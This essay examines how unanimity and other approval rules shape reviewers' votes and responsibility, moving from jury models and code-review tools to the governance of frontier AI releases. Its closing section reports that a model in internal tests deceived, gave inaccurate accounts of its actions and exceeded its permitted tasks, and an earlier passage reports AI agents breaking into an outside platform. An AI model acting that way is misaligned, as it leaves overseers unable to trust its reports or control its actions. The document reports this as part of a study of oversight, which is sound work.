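When a release needs every reviewer's approval, a careful and honest reviewer can have a good reason to approve software that her own tests suggest is unsafe. Three approvals therefore may not mean that all three reviewers think the software is ready. Anyone who wants to treat the board as a single agent will probably assume they do, because a verdict that every member shares looks like the board's own opinion.

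Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, made this argument about juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so she can suppose that they will when she decides how to vote. If they do, they have presumably seen signs of guilt, which together may outweigh her own doubts.

### Approving against one's own evidence

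Suppose a new version is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone checks it. Each reviewer privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. The safety reviewer's test indicates that the version is unsafe. Based on that result alone, there is a 30% chance that the version is safe.

Her vote matters only if her two colleagues approve. If they approve only after good results, her vote matters only when there are two good results and one bad one. The probability of getting those results is:

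- If the version is safe: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147
- If the version is unsafe: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

The chance that the version is safe is therefore 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.7. If she thinks releasing an unsafe version is exactly as bad as blocking a safe one, she should approve.

The reviewers can't all reason this way, however. If everyone approved whatever her test showed, the approvals would carry no information. The safety reviewer would be back at 30%, and she should refuse. To find out what they will do, we need an equilibrium, in which no reviewer could do better by changing only her own way of voting. If all three vote in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which reviewers with good results always approve and those with bad results approve with some probability *x*. It must make approving and refusing equally attractive to a reviewer with a bad result:

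((0.7 + 0.3*x*) / (0.3 + 0.7*x*))² × 3/7 = 1

The fraction is the rate at which a colleague approves a safe version divided by the rate at which she approves an unsafe one. We square it because there are two colleagues, and we multiply by 3/7 because the reviewer's own bad result lowers the odds that the version is safe by that factor. The solution is about 0.31, so a reviewer with a bad result approves almost a third of the time.

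The table compares this strategic voting with honest voting, in which everyone follows her own test, and adds a larger board of seven. (Under majority rule, honest voting is already an equilibrium. A vote matters only when the others are evenly split, so their results cancel out.)

| Board and rule | Unsafe versions released | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity, honest | 2.7% | 65.7% |
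| Three, unanimity, strategic | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| Three, majority | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Seven, unanimity, honest | 0.02% | 91.8% |
| Seven, unanimity, strategic | 19.2% | 48.3% |
| Seven, majority | 12.6% | 12.6% |

When reviewers vote strategically, the larger unanimous board releases more unsafe versions than the smaller one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that adding jurors to a unanimous jury can likewise make it more likely to convict an innocent person. In the example, the unanimity rule still releases fewer unsafe versions than majority rule with three reviewers, but with seven it does worse than majority rule on both kinds of error.

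Strategic voting also makes three approvals weaker evidence that a version is safe. A version that all three reviewers approve is safe 93% of the time if they vote honestly, but only 78% of the time if they vote strategically. With strategic voting, at least one reviewer approved despite a bad result in 42% of releases. In the earlier discussion of judgments, the board accepted a statement only when every member accepted it. We can't apply that rule by counting strategic approvals, because an approval may not show what the reviewer accepts.

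However, the strategic reviewers vote this way because they want the board to decide correctly, not for private gain. For the board of three, it lowers the overall error rate slightly, from 34% to 32%. Because each reviewer chooses her vote for its effect on the joint decision, the three look more like parts of one agent with a single aim, even though their votes are weaker evidence of what any of them believes.

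### When the argument fails

In the calculation, both errors were equally bad. If releasing an unsafe version is *k* times as bad as blocking a safe one, a reviewer should approve only if the odds of safety are better than *k* to one. After two good results and one bad one, the odds are 7 to 3. So if an unsafe release is at least two and a third times as bad, the safety reviewer should follow her own bad result, and the strategic argument no longer applies. Many companies would accept that ratio for a release that could expose customers' data. But honest voting is harder to sustain on a larger board. With seven reviewers, six good results and one bad one, an unsafe release would have to be about 69 times as bad as blocking a safe one for the reviewer with the bad result to vote against release.

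The reviewers also have to be answering the same question, as jurors do. In the company's review, each person checks a different area. If the security reviewer finds a weakness in the login page, her colleagues' approvals are little evidence of whether it is real. Even if she assumes that safety and quality are fine, the chance that security is adequate stays near 30%, so she should refuse. Giving reviewers separate areas therefore makes each vote more likely to reflect what the reviewer found.

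Voting in order doesn't remove the problem. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* credits Dekel and Piccione with showing in 2000 that the same surprising predictions hold when jurors vote one after another. Suppose all three reviewers test the same thing and the product reviewer votes last. If she sees two approvals, takes them to be honest, and weighs the two errors equally, she should approve whether her own result is good or bad. Her approval may then provide no information about the software, even though her choice settles the outcome and, according to the logic of "seeing to it that", she alone strictly sees to the release.

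### Votes in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave groups of three or six people a jury-like problem in which each person had private information about the right answer. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous, and some could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

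The model explained individual votes well but was less accurate about group decisions. Small differences in how individuals vote can become large differences in what groups decide, because the chance of unanimous approval is the product of the members' chances of approving. In the example with three reviewers, if those with bad results approved 40% of the time instead of 31%, the share of unsafe versions released would rise from 14% to almost 20%.

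These votes show that people sometimes go against their own information when every vote is needed, but they don't show why. A participant may have worked out when her vote would matter. Or she may have had a vague feeling that one person shouldn't block everyone else, which would lead to the same vote and would probably be more common in an office.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared unanimity with simple majority and two-thirds majority. They also varied whether group members wanted the same thing or had conflicting interests. When members couldn't talk to each other, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, as theory predicted. When they could talk, these differences were much smaller, and groups made more efficient decisions under all three rules.

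### Talking before the vote

Discussion helps if the three reviewers want the same thing. Before voting, they tell each other their test results. If two results are good and one is bad, all three put the chance of safety at 70% and approve. If one is good and two are bad, they put it at 30% and refuse. Because they always vote alike, the board reaches the same decision whether the company requires two approvals or three. It makes each kind of error 21.6% of the time, as it would by majority vote.

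The safety reviewer may still approve after a bad result of her own, but she no longer has to guess what her colleagues found. She approves because she has heard the evidence and thinks the version is probably safe. Her vote now expresses her own opinion, which her colleagues share, so it supports the claim that the board has a single view much better than three approvals given without discussion would.

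Coughlan's reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, drew partly on communication, and Gerardi and Yariv later developed a theoretical model of deliberation. Coughlan also considered mistrials. If a split vote leads to a new review instead of blocking the release, a reviewer can no longer assume that her vote matters only when her two colleagues approve. It also matters when they both refuse, because a third refusal would be final. If they approve, her refusal delays the release rather than blocking it outright, so she has less reason to go against her own test.

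Members are harder to get to speak honestly when they want different things. Suppose the product reviewer would release a version even if it had only a 30% chance of being safe. She has to persuade two colleagues who are more cautious, so she may say that her test went well when it didn't. If they expect this, they will ignore her even when she is telling the truth. Mathis (2011) notes that in a model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen, requiring a unanimous vote does worse than other rules at getting people to share everything they know, even though it seems to give them the strongest reasons to share.

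Mathis extends that work to cases in which people can produce verifiable evidence. This suits software better than a model in which people can only make claims, because a reviewer can show her colleagues a test log. If she could easily produce one and doesn't, they may reasonably suspect that the results were bad.

The rule may also affect how much evidence there is to discuss. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can vote for one of two options or keep collecting information, and stops when enough members vote for the same option. Impatient members can do more harm under simple majority rule than under rules that require more votes. In this model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument takes each juror's evidence as given, so both models could be right about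 the same company. A unanimity rule might make reviewers gather better evidence while also giving them a reason to vote against that evidence if they don't talk to each other.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who approves despite a bad test result takes a risk that these models leave out. If the release harms customers, they may learn about the test result and blame her for ignoring it.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a person's responsibility for an outcome by how close she came to being pivotal. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other people's choices that would have to change before her own choice made the difference.

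When all three reviewers approve under the unanimity rule, each is pivotal, so each has a degree of 1. Under the two-of-three rule, one colleague would have to switch before a reviewer's vote became pivotal, so each has a degree of 1/2. If all three refuse under unanimity, each has a degree of 1/3, because both of her colleagues would have to change their votes before hers mattered. The measure therefore assigns each reviewer less responsibility for a unanimous refusal than for a unanimous approval. It also assigns some responsibility to the first reviewer to refuse, unlike the definition based on whether she could have guaranteed a release.

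Three experiments by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), reported in *Finding fault*, suggest that people judge in a similar way. In the teams they studied, some pairs of members were complements, who contributed to the team's result only if both succeeded. Others were substitutes, so one success was enough. Participants blamed a person more for the team's loss if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. This makes sense because a complement's success is wasted when the other person fails, whereas a substitute's success makes up for the failure.

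Reviewers under a unanimity rule are complements, because each one's approval is needed. If two of them approve an urgent repair and the third never gets round to checking it, these results suggest that customers would blame her more than if either colleague's approval could have replaced hers. However, the people in the experiments had failed at a task. A reviewer who refuses because she has found a serious flaw has done her job, and observers may judge her differently.

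People can also judge how important somebody is before anyone has acted. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (*Making a positive difference*, 2023) call this criticality and find that it is closely linked to how people think about responsibility. When a release needs unanimous approval, every reviewer is critical to it because it can't happen without her, but no reviewer is critical to blocking it because any of the others could do so.

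*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) reports an experiment in which three people voted one after another on a decision that affected others, who could then punish them. Those affected punished a pivotal voter significantly more than the other voters. But comparing pivotal and non-pivotal supporters of a decision requires a rule, such as majority voting, under which it can pass with votes to spare. When a board needs every member's approval, every vote to approve is pivotal, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would divide the blame.

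Bartling and colleagues also found that some voters avoided being pivotal by leaving the deciding vote to someone later. Under majority rule, the second of three voters can vote against an unpopular option that she secretly wants and hope that the third will vote it through. Under unanimity, a supporter can't do this because her refusal would end the matter, but an opponent can leave the refusal to someone else. A reviewer who doubts the software but doesn't want to be the one who blocks it can approve early and hope that a colleague will refuse. If her colleagues do the same, the software goes out although all three had doubts.

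Being pivotal may not attract blame. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis from Hamburg, reports a failure to replicate the main result. The people affected punished voters according to how unkind their decisions were, whether or not those decisions were pivotal. They also seemed to punish voters less for choosing the default option, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for other motives. If the thesis is right, customers might blame a reviewer who knowingly approved a dangerous release just as much under the two-of-three rule, even if her vote wasn't needed.

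None of these experiments tested whether a group that needs unanimous approval seems more like a single agent than a group that decides by majority, and it appears that no other study has either. Researchers could tell every participant that all three members of a review board approved a software release, but tell only half of the participants that the company required all three approvals. They could then ask whether the board released the software or the three people did. The votes would need to be the same in both conditions because participants might otherwise be responding to the reviewers' agreement and not to the rule.

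### Waiting for somebody else to review

There is better evidence about a more practical problem, the bystander effect, in which people do less when they think someone else will act. Engineers at Meta often ask a whole team to review a code change without naming anyone. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that this slowed reviews because each team member could leave the work to another.

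Researchers ran a randomized trial at Meta with about 12,500 people who submitted code changes. When someone had assigned only a team to review a change, the system also assigned one person, picked at random from the three most suitable reviewers. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review. The researchers found no sign that reviewers were rushing, and Meta adopted the system for all changes assigned only to a team.

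A change at Meta needs only one acceptance, so the trial's results apply to a rule under which any reviewer can do the job for everyone. A unanimity rule with named reviewers already prevents them from waiting for someone else to do the job, since nobody else can sign for the security reviewer. But it may cause other delays, because the release has to wait for the slowest of the three. Rigby and colleagues cite an earlier study of WebKit, the software behind some web browsers, in which reviews took longer when reviewers had more work waiting. A company that requires three approvals for everything will lengthen all its reviewers' queues.

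Naming all three reviewers doesn't stop them from relying on one another's care, either. Suppose one careful reviewer would catch a certain kind of flaw 80% of the time. Three working independently would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each assumes that the others will be thorough and is only half as likely to catch it, all three will miss it 21.6% of the time, which is slightly worse than the 20% for one careful reviewer.

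The trial at Meta didn't vary the number of approvals, so it can't show whether reviewers become less careful when others must approve too. A company could find out by randomly assigning some changes to one reviewer and others to three, and comparing how long each person spends reading the code. Some review tools already record this time, including one from SmartBear that has done so since 2006 to identify people who approve a change after looking at it too briefly for its size.

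## What software release rules require of each reviewer

A company that wants three careful reviews first has to know which reviews its rule requires. "Three approvals" might mean approvals from three named people, from any three engineers, or from one person in each of three teams. We can work out what a rule requires in four steps:

1. State the outcome exactly. A rule may settle whether the company has approved a release without settling whether customers get it.
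2. List the minimal approving sets. If everyone in such a set approves, that is enough, but the approvals of a smaller part of it are not.
3. List who can block the outcome, alone or together.
4. See who belongs to every approving set.

The original unanimity rule has one minimal approving set, which contains all three reviewers. The two-of-three rule has three minimal approving sets, one for each pair, and no reviewer belongs to all of them. If a rule counts only approvals, a reviewer can block a release alone exactly when she belongs to every approving set. If she is missing from even one, the people in that set can approve the release without her.

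### One approval from each role

Suppose the company now has two security reviewers, Ines and Oscar, one safety reviewer, Ruth, and three product reviewers, Dan, Leila and Tom. A release passes once somebody from each role has approved it. That gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 minimal approving sets.

| | With Dan | With Leila | With Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Ines | Ines, Ruth, Dan | Ines, Ruth, Leila | Ines, Ruth, Tom |
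| With Oscar | Oscar, Ruth, Dan | Oscar, Ruth, Leila | Oscar, Ruth, Tom |

Only Ruth belongs to all six of the smallest groups that can approve a release, so only she can block one alone. If she approves, it takes both security reviewers or all three product reviewers to block it. A release needs a security reviewer's approval, but either Ines or Oscar can give it.

The six people can vote in 64 ways, and the release passes in 21 of them. Ruth is pivotal in all 21, meaning the release would fail if she alone changed her vote. One of the security reviewers is pivotal in the 14 where the other doesn't approve, and one of the product reviewers is pivotal in nine. Everyone who approved is pivotal in only six.

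Suppose Oscar approves along with Ines, Ruth and Dan. If we treat the votes as simultaneous, the four are not a strict joint agent, because the release would have passed with only one of the security approvers, Ines or Oscar. Oscar's approval makes both of them inessential, although Ines did just what she would have done without him. Ines and Oscar each still belong to a strict set with Ruth and Dan, so Sergot would count both as contributors.

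So if a manager asks for a second security approval as a precaution but doesn't change the rule, neither security reviewer becomes essential. If the rule itself requires two security approvals, there are only three minimal approving sets, and Ines, Oscar and Ruth belong to all of them.

Developers can set up both versions on GitHub, a website where they store and review code. They propose a change as a "pull request" and merge it into the main code once it meets the project's requirements. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a project can name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to the files that control login.

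Roles can also overlap. If Ruth joins the product team and the system counts her approval for both roles, she and either security reviewer are enough. Dan, Leila and Tom then belong to no minimal approving set, so the product review requirement adds no further check. Gerrit, an open-source code review tool, can prevent this. According to Gerrit's *Submit Requirements*, a project can create separate voting categories and require a minimum number of different people to vote across them.

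### When any one reviewer, or any three, will do

A rule that lists required reviewers doesn't always require approval from all of them. GitHub lets a project name "code owners" for particular files and require their approval for changes. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is sufficient, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. But a pull request that changes two files with different owners needs approval from an owner of each, so which groups of reviewers can approve a change depends on the files it touches. It also depends on who can edit the list of owners, which is why GitHub advises projects to give that list an owner too.

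GitHub's *Deployments and environments* states that a project can list up to six people or teams as "required reviewers" for a deployment, which puts software into use, but that only one of them needs to approve. A company that listed its three reviewers, expecting that all of them would have to approve, would let any one of them release the software. A rejection makes the deployment fail, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, so the first reviewer to respond apparently decides the outcome.

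Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a small group of "API owners" who decide which new features websites can use. They approve a feature by writing "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Chromium's *Blink API owners* requires three LGTMs to ship or change a feature, but only one to start an experiment. Chromium's *Launching Features* exempts changes that web developers wouldn't notice from this process.

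If five owners were available, any three could approve shipping a feature. There would be ten such minimal approving sets, and no owner would belong to all of them. Three owners would have to withhold approval to block the feature. The owners approve in public and number their approvals. In a spring 2026 thread on Chromium's *Blink dev* mailing list, one person wrote "LGTM2" under a proposal for decorating the gaps in page layouts, and another followed with "LGTM3". Anyone reading the thread could see which approval completed the set.

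According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can now let Copilot, the company's AI reviewer, give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. When it is on, two people and Copilot can be enough for a project that requires three approvals. If Copilot has already approved, we can treat its approval as part of the circumstances, like a passed test, and the two people together can guarantee that the change has its three approvals. If Copilot hasn't yet responded, they can't guarantee this, because it might not approve.

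### Essential to an approval, but unable to block it

Suppose the original three reviewers must all approve a release unless a manager overrules a refusal. If all three approve and the manager does nothing, the release passes because of their votes. No two of them guaranteed this, because the third could have refused and the manager might have let the refusal stand. So the three reviewers are a strict joint agent of the approval. But none of them has a veto, because the manager could have overruled a refusal.

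The manager's power also changes who blocks a release. If the safety reviewer refuses and the manager lets her refusal stand, together they see to it that the release fails, which neither could have guaranteed alone. So a rejection can now be a strict joint act of a reviewer and the manager, though not of the board.

GitHub gives a similar power to more people. A reviewer who chooses "request changes" blocks a pull request until she approves it. (Under the separate set of controls described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, only an administrator's request has this effect.) But if the reviewer isn't available, anyone with permission to edit the code can dismiss her review, though they must give a reason, according to GitHub's *Dismissing a pull request review*. Projects can let only named people, teams or programs dismiss reviews. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*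 (2026) extended this option to rulesets, its newer controls.

However, dismissing an objection doesn't supply a missing approval. Suppose Ines requests changes while Oscar, Ruth and Dan approve. If a colleague dismisses Ines's review, the pull request has everything it needs. But if Ruth requests changes instead, dismissing her review still leaves the pull request without a safety approval, because nobody else can give one.

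However, a project can let certain people bypass its rules. On GitHub, administrators can bypass the rules for a protected branch unless the project turns on a setting that stops them. If administrators can bypass the rules, Ruth has a veto over the reviewers' approval of the change but not over merging it, because an administrator can merge it without her approval.

### When an objection outweighs an approval

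Some systems count objections as well as approvals. Gerrit lets reviewers score a change from −2 to +2. In Gerrit's example, a change meets the review requirement if it has at least one +2 from someone other than its uploader, and no −2. A +1 means the change looks good but someone else must approve it, so it doesn't count towards the requirement. A −1 means the reviewer would prefer not to accept the change, but it doesn't block it.

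If three people can review the change, any one of them alone is a minimal approving set. But each can also block the change with a −2, even though she doesn't belong to every approving set. Under a rule like this, we can't find everyone who has a veto just by looking for people who belong to all the sets.

The vetoes also affect who guarantees the result. Suppose one reviewer votes +2 and her two colleagues don't vote. She alone doesn't guarantee that the change meets the requirement, because either colleague could have voted −2. Only all three together guarantee it. Strict joint agency therefore credits the result to all three, including the two who may never have read the change. Sergot's treatment of abstainers in Britain's 2016 referendum has the same consequence. Crediting non-voters is acceptable as a description of control, but a company that wants to know who checked the software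 should record approvals separately from unused vetoes.

A −2 isn't always final, because Gerrit lets a project define conditions that override a requirement, for instance in an emergency. A project can also set a stricter rule that every human reviewer except the change's owner must vote +2. This is a real unanimity rule, but the people who must approve are whoever has been named as a reviewer of that change. Some reviewers are listed only by email address and can't vote because they have no Gerrit account. If one of them is on the list, the change can never meet the requirement. The person who added that reviewer has blocked the change, because the reviewer had no choice to make.

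The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, gives objectors more power over code. A code change normally needs three +1 votes and no −1 votes. A −1 from a qualified voter is a veto that only she can lift. The veto is valid only if she gives a technical reason, such as a security weakness.

Apache projects can also use "lazy consensus", in which someone announces a plan and goes ahead unless anybody objects within a few days. The Apache Software Foundation's *Decision Making* lists this as the form of approval for code changes, although projects that require review before a change goes in can't use it for code. Lazy consensus requires no approvals, but the result still depends on everyone else not objecting. In the Apache Incubator's *How decisions get made*, a lesson for new projects, silence means that people had a fair chance to object, not that they shared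 a judgment.

The Foundation doesn't allow vetoes on releases. A release needs at least three +1 votes from members of the project's management committee, and more votes for it than against. In a committee of seven, three votes in favor and four abstentions are enough. The three votes in favor don't guarantee approval by themselves, since the other four members could have voted against. They do guarantee it when combined with any two of the abstentions, because at most two members could then vote against. There are therefore six strict sets of five people, and each abstainer belongs to three of them.

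Treating code changes and releases differently makes good practical sense. A developer can revise and resubmit a rejected change while other work continues. A veto on a release would let one person hold back everyone's finished work, which is close to the deadlock that Hobbes feared.

### Approved, merged and released

If an engineer has to start the release after the three reviewers approve it, the reviewers bring about its approval but not the release itself. No group can guarantee the release without the engineer, so she can block it by doing nothing, even if company policy gives her no right to refuse.

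Apache explicitly separates the committee's vote on whether a package is ready from the final decision, which in most cases lies with the release manager, the person who prepares the package. In Gerrit, meeting the requirements only makes it possible for someone to submit (merge) a change. In an older version of Chromium's process, developers turned a new feature on for all users as a separate step after getting three LGTMs ("looks good to me" approvals).

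On GitHub, a project can have pull requests merge automatically once they meet every requirement, but customers may still have to wait for a deployment. When a deployment needs approval, the reviewer clicks "Approve and deploy", and the deployment goes ahead provided any other checks have passed. Release then follows approval almost immediately, unless the project has set a waiting period, which can last up to 30 days.

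Reviewers approve a particular version of the code, but a developer may add new code to the pull request afterwards. GitHub can cancel the earlier approvals when this happens, but only if the project chooses that setting. Without it, somebody could use three approvals to merge code that none of the reviewers had seen.

A compromise setting keeps the old approvals but requires someone other than its author to approve the latest code. Suppose Ines and Ruth approve one version, the developer changes it, and Dan approves the result. Together the reviewers have given the three required approvals, but only Dan approved the version that was merged.

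The table applies the four steps to these processes. The last column includes only the people who approved, with their approvals treated as simultaneous, and leaves out unused vetoes.

| Process | Approvals needed | Who can block alone | Who can overrule or bypass | Is approval strictly joint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, required teams | the number set for each team | anyone her team can't replace; anyone who requests changes | people who may dismiss requested changes; people with bypass rights | if two or more people approve and none is surplus |
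| GitHub, code owners | one owner for each owned file | a file's only owner; anyone who requests changes | the same people | only if the change needs different owners and no approval is surplus |
| GitHub, deployments | one listed reviewer | apparently, a reviewer who rejects before anyone approves | administrators, by default | no, one person is enough |
| Gerrit, example rule | one +2 | anyone who can vote −2 | anyone the project's override conditions allow | no, one person is enough |
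| Gerrit, all human reviewers | a +2 from each, except the change's owner | each of those reviewers | anyone the project's override conditions allow | yes, if there are at least two |
| Apache, code change by vote | three +1 | any qualified voter with a technical reason | nobody | if exactly three approve |
| Apache, release | three +1, and more for than against | no voter has a veto, but the release manager usually decides | enough votes in favor outweigh a refusal | if no approval is surplus |
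| Chromium, new web feature | three API owners | nobody, if at least four owners are available | other owners can supply the three approvals | if exactly three approve |

### What reasons the reviewers have to share

None of these rules requires reviewers to plan a release together, so people can satisfy any of them without a shared intention in Bratman's sense. A GitHub reviewer can approve a deployment without leaving a comment. Projects can require developers to resolve every comment on a pull request before merging it, which makes people respond to one another, but a reviewer with no comments can still approve without any discussion. Gerrit defines what each score means but doesn't require voters to explain their choice.

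Apache asks for reasons mainly from people who object, so a veto comes with a stated reason, but three people may approve a change for unrelated reasons. Where a project requires review first, a +1 strongly implies that the voter has tested the change herself, and may also suggest that she is willing to help. But the Foundation treats a vote as a formal expression of opinion, not of commitment, and counts it even if the voter never helps. Three +1 votes are therefore hard to read as a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, unless the voters have some further understanding among themselves.

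Chromium comes closest to requiring common reasons. According to Chromium's *Blink Values in Practice*, developers must present a series of documents about a proposed feature, and the API owners weigh its benefits against risks such as websites that stop working. The project has sometimes accepted a high risk for a large benefit, but only after a careful public explanation, as it did with WebUSB, which lets websites communicate with USB devices. The owners meet weekly and give reasons when a decision might otherwise be unclear. Chrome for Developers' *What are Blink Intents?* adds that the owners must be committed to the project's mission and values.

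These standards can outlast any particular owner, and the owners must approve significant changes to the process. On Pettit's account, this makes the owners a better candidate for a group agent than reviewers who only fill in forms. The evidence for this is their common standards and regular meetings, not the three LGTMs. If three owners accepted a certain risk when they approved a feature in May, and three others approved a different feature in June because they considered the same risk unacceptable, both features would have enough approvals.

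## Who approves the release of a frontier AI model, and whose act it is

A major new web feature in Chromium needs approval from three API owners, but OpenAI can release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, on one person's decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles frontier models that might cause severe harm. Under this policy, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes every final decision about deploying a model. A Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster". Within the company's management, then, the only minimal approving set contains one person.

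### An adviser that can't refuse

Before OpenAI deploys a model, its staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat. The advisory group reads the results and can ask for deeper tests. If a model reaches either level, the group also assesses the safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions for the release. The leadership makes the final decision in every case.

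When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. That is the only question on which it does so, and the answer determines only whether the model goes through the process, so the group still can't block a release.

Even the group's recommendation may not be a joint act of its members. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI doesn't describe a vote. If four members wanted to delay a model and the chair didn't, the group could still recommend releasing it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

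The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group. A release would then need approval from both the group and the chief executive. However, a chief executive who appoints the group could decline to reappoint members who refused too often, so the group's veto would be more secure if somebody else appointed its members.

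### A committee that can stop a release

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders, and a nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in exchange for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, the concessions let the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

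The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention this power. It lets the committee review decisions and "the Board" reverse them, but OpenAI now has two boards, one for the nonprofit and one for the company.

It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval in advance. Not For Private Gain writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right", but the nonprofit board has not published the document defining its authority. The answer matters most when the committee does nothing. If a release needs its approval, the minimal approving set contains the chief executive and the committee, and silence blocks the release. If the committee can only step in to stop a release, silence lets it go ahead, much as it does under Apache's lazy consensus. The committee may be too overstretched to act, since its members are part-time directors and the coalition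 found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. His testimony shows that the committee can influence releases in practice, but not whether it must approve each model. The company could have agreed to the delays voluntarily, and a final review isn't necessarily an approval.

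OpenAI's two boards also have almost the same members. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit board alone. If both boards approved a release, it would look like two approvals, but the second would add little because nearly everyone would have voted twice.

OpenAI's restructuring agreements limit the reasons people may act on, which approval rules for software rarely do. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Such a rule could help a board form consistent judgments of its own. But OpenAI hasn't publicly defined which decisions are about safety and security. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to someone who isn't a director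 but whom the chief executive designates to decide on a release.

OpenAI has said it will revise the framework. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain points out that it had not done so.

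In November, OpenAI described a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording gives neither body a veto.

### Oversight without a vote

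Particular companies within OpenAI's group also have legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law. In the European Union, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the most powerful models, and its board oversees the risks they pose.

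The document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment, and that framework gives the Irish board no part in the decision. The Irish company's directors may have powers under company law to keep a model out of Europe, but neither framework describes a way for them to do so. The company that answers to European regulators for a model therefore needn't be the one whose officers decided to release it.

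Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gives some approval powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, provides for Risk Reports, some of which outside experts review. An April revision gave the Trust the power to request these reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

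Choosing a reviewer is thus an example of a unanimity rule, because Anthropic must select someone and the Trust must agree. But the Trust's power to reject a reviewer doesn't let it reject a model. An approved reviewer might write a very critical report, and these provisions wouldn't by themselves stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

The table classifies each body by its part in a release.

| Body | Part in releasing a model | Can it stop the release? |
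|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | adviser | no |
| OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated person | final decider within management | yes, by refusing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | can overrule management, and may be a required approver | yes, under the restructuring agreements |
| "The Board" in OpenAI's framework | can overrule management | yes, by reversing the decision |
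| OpenAI Ireland Limited's board | oversees risk in the European Union | neither framework describes such a power |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | required approver of outside reviewers | not through its power over reviewers |

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

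The Greek report *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* (reporter.gr), based on *The Wall Street Journal*, gives a fuller account. The model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less prone to what Jain called laziness. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist through obstacles.

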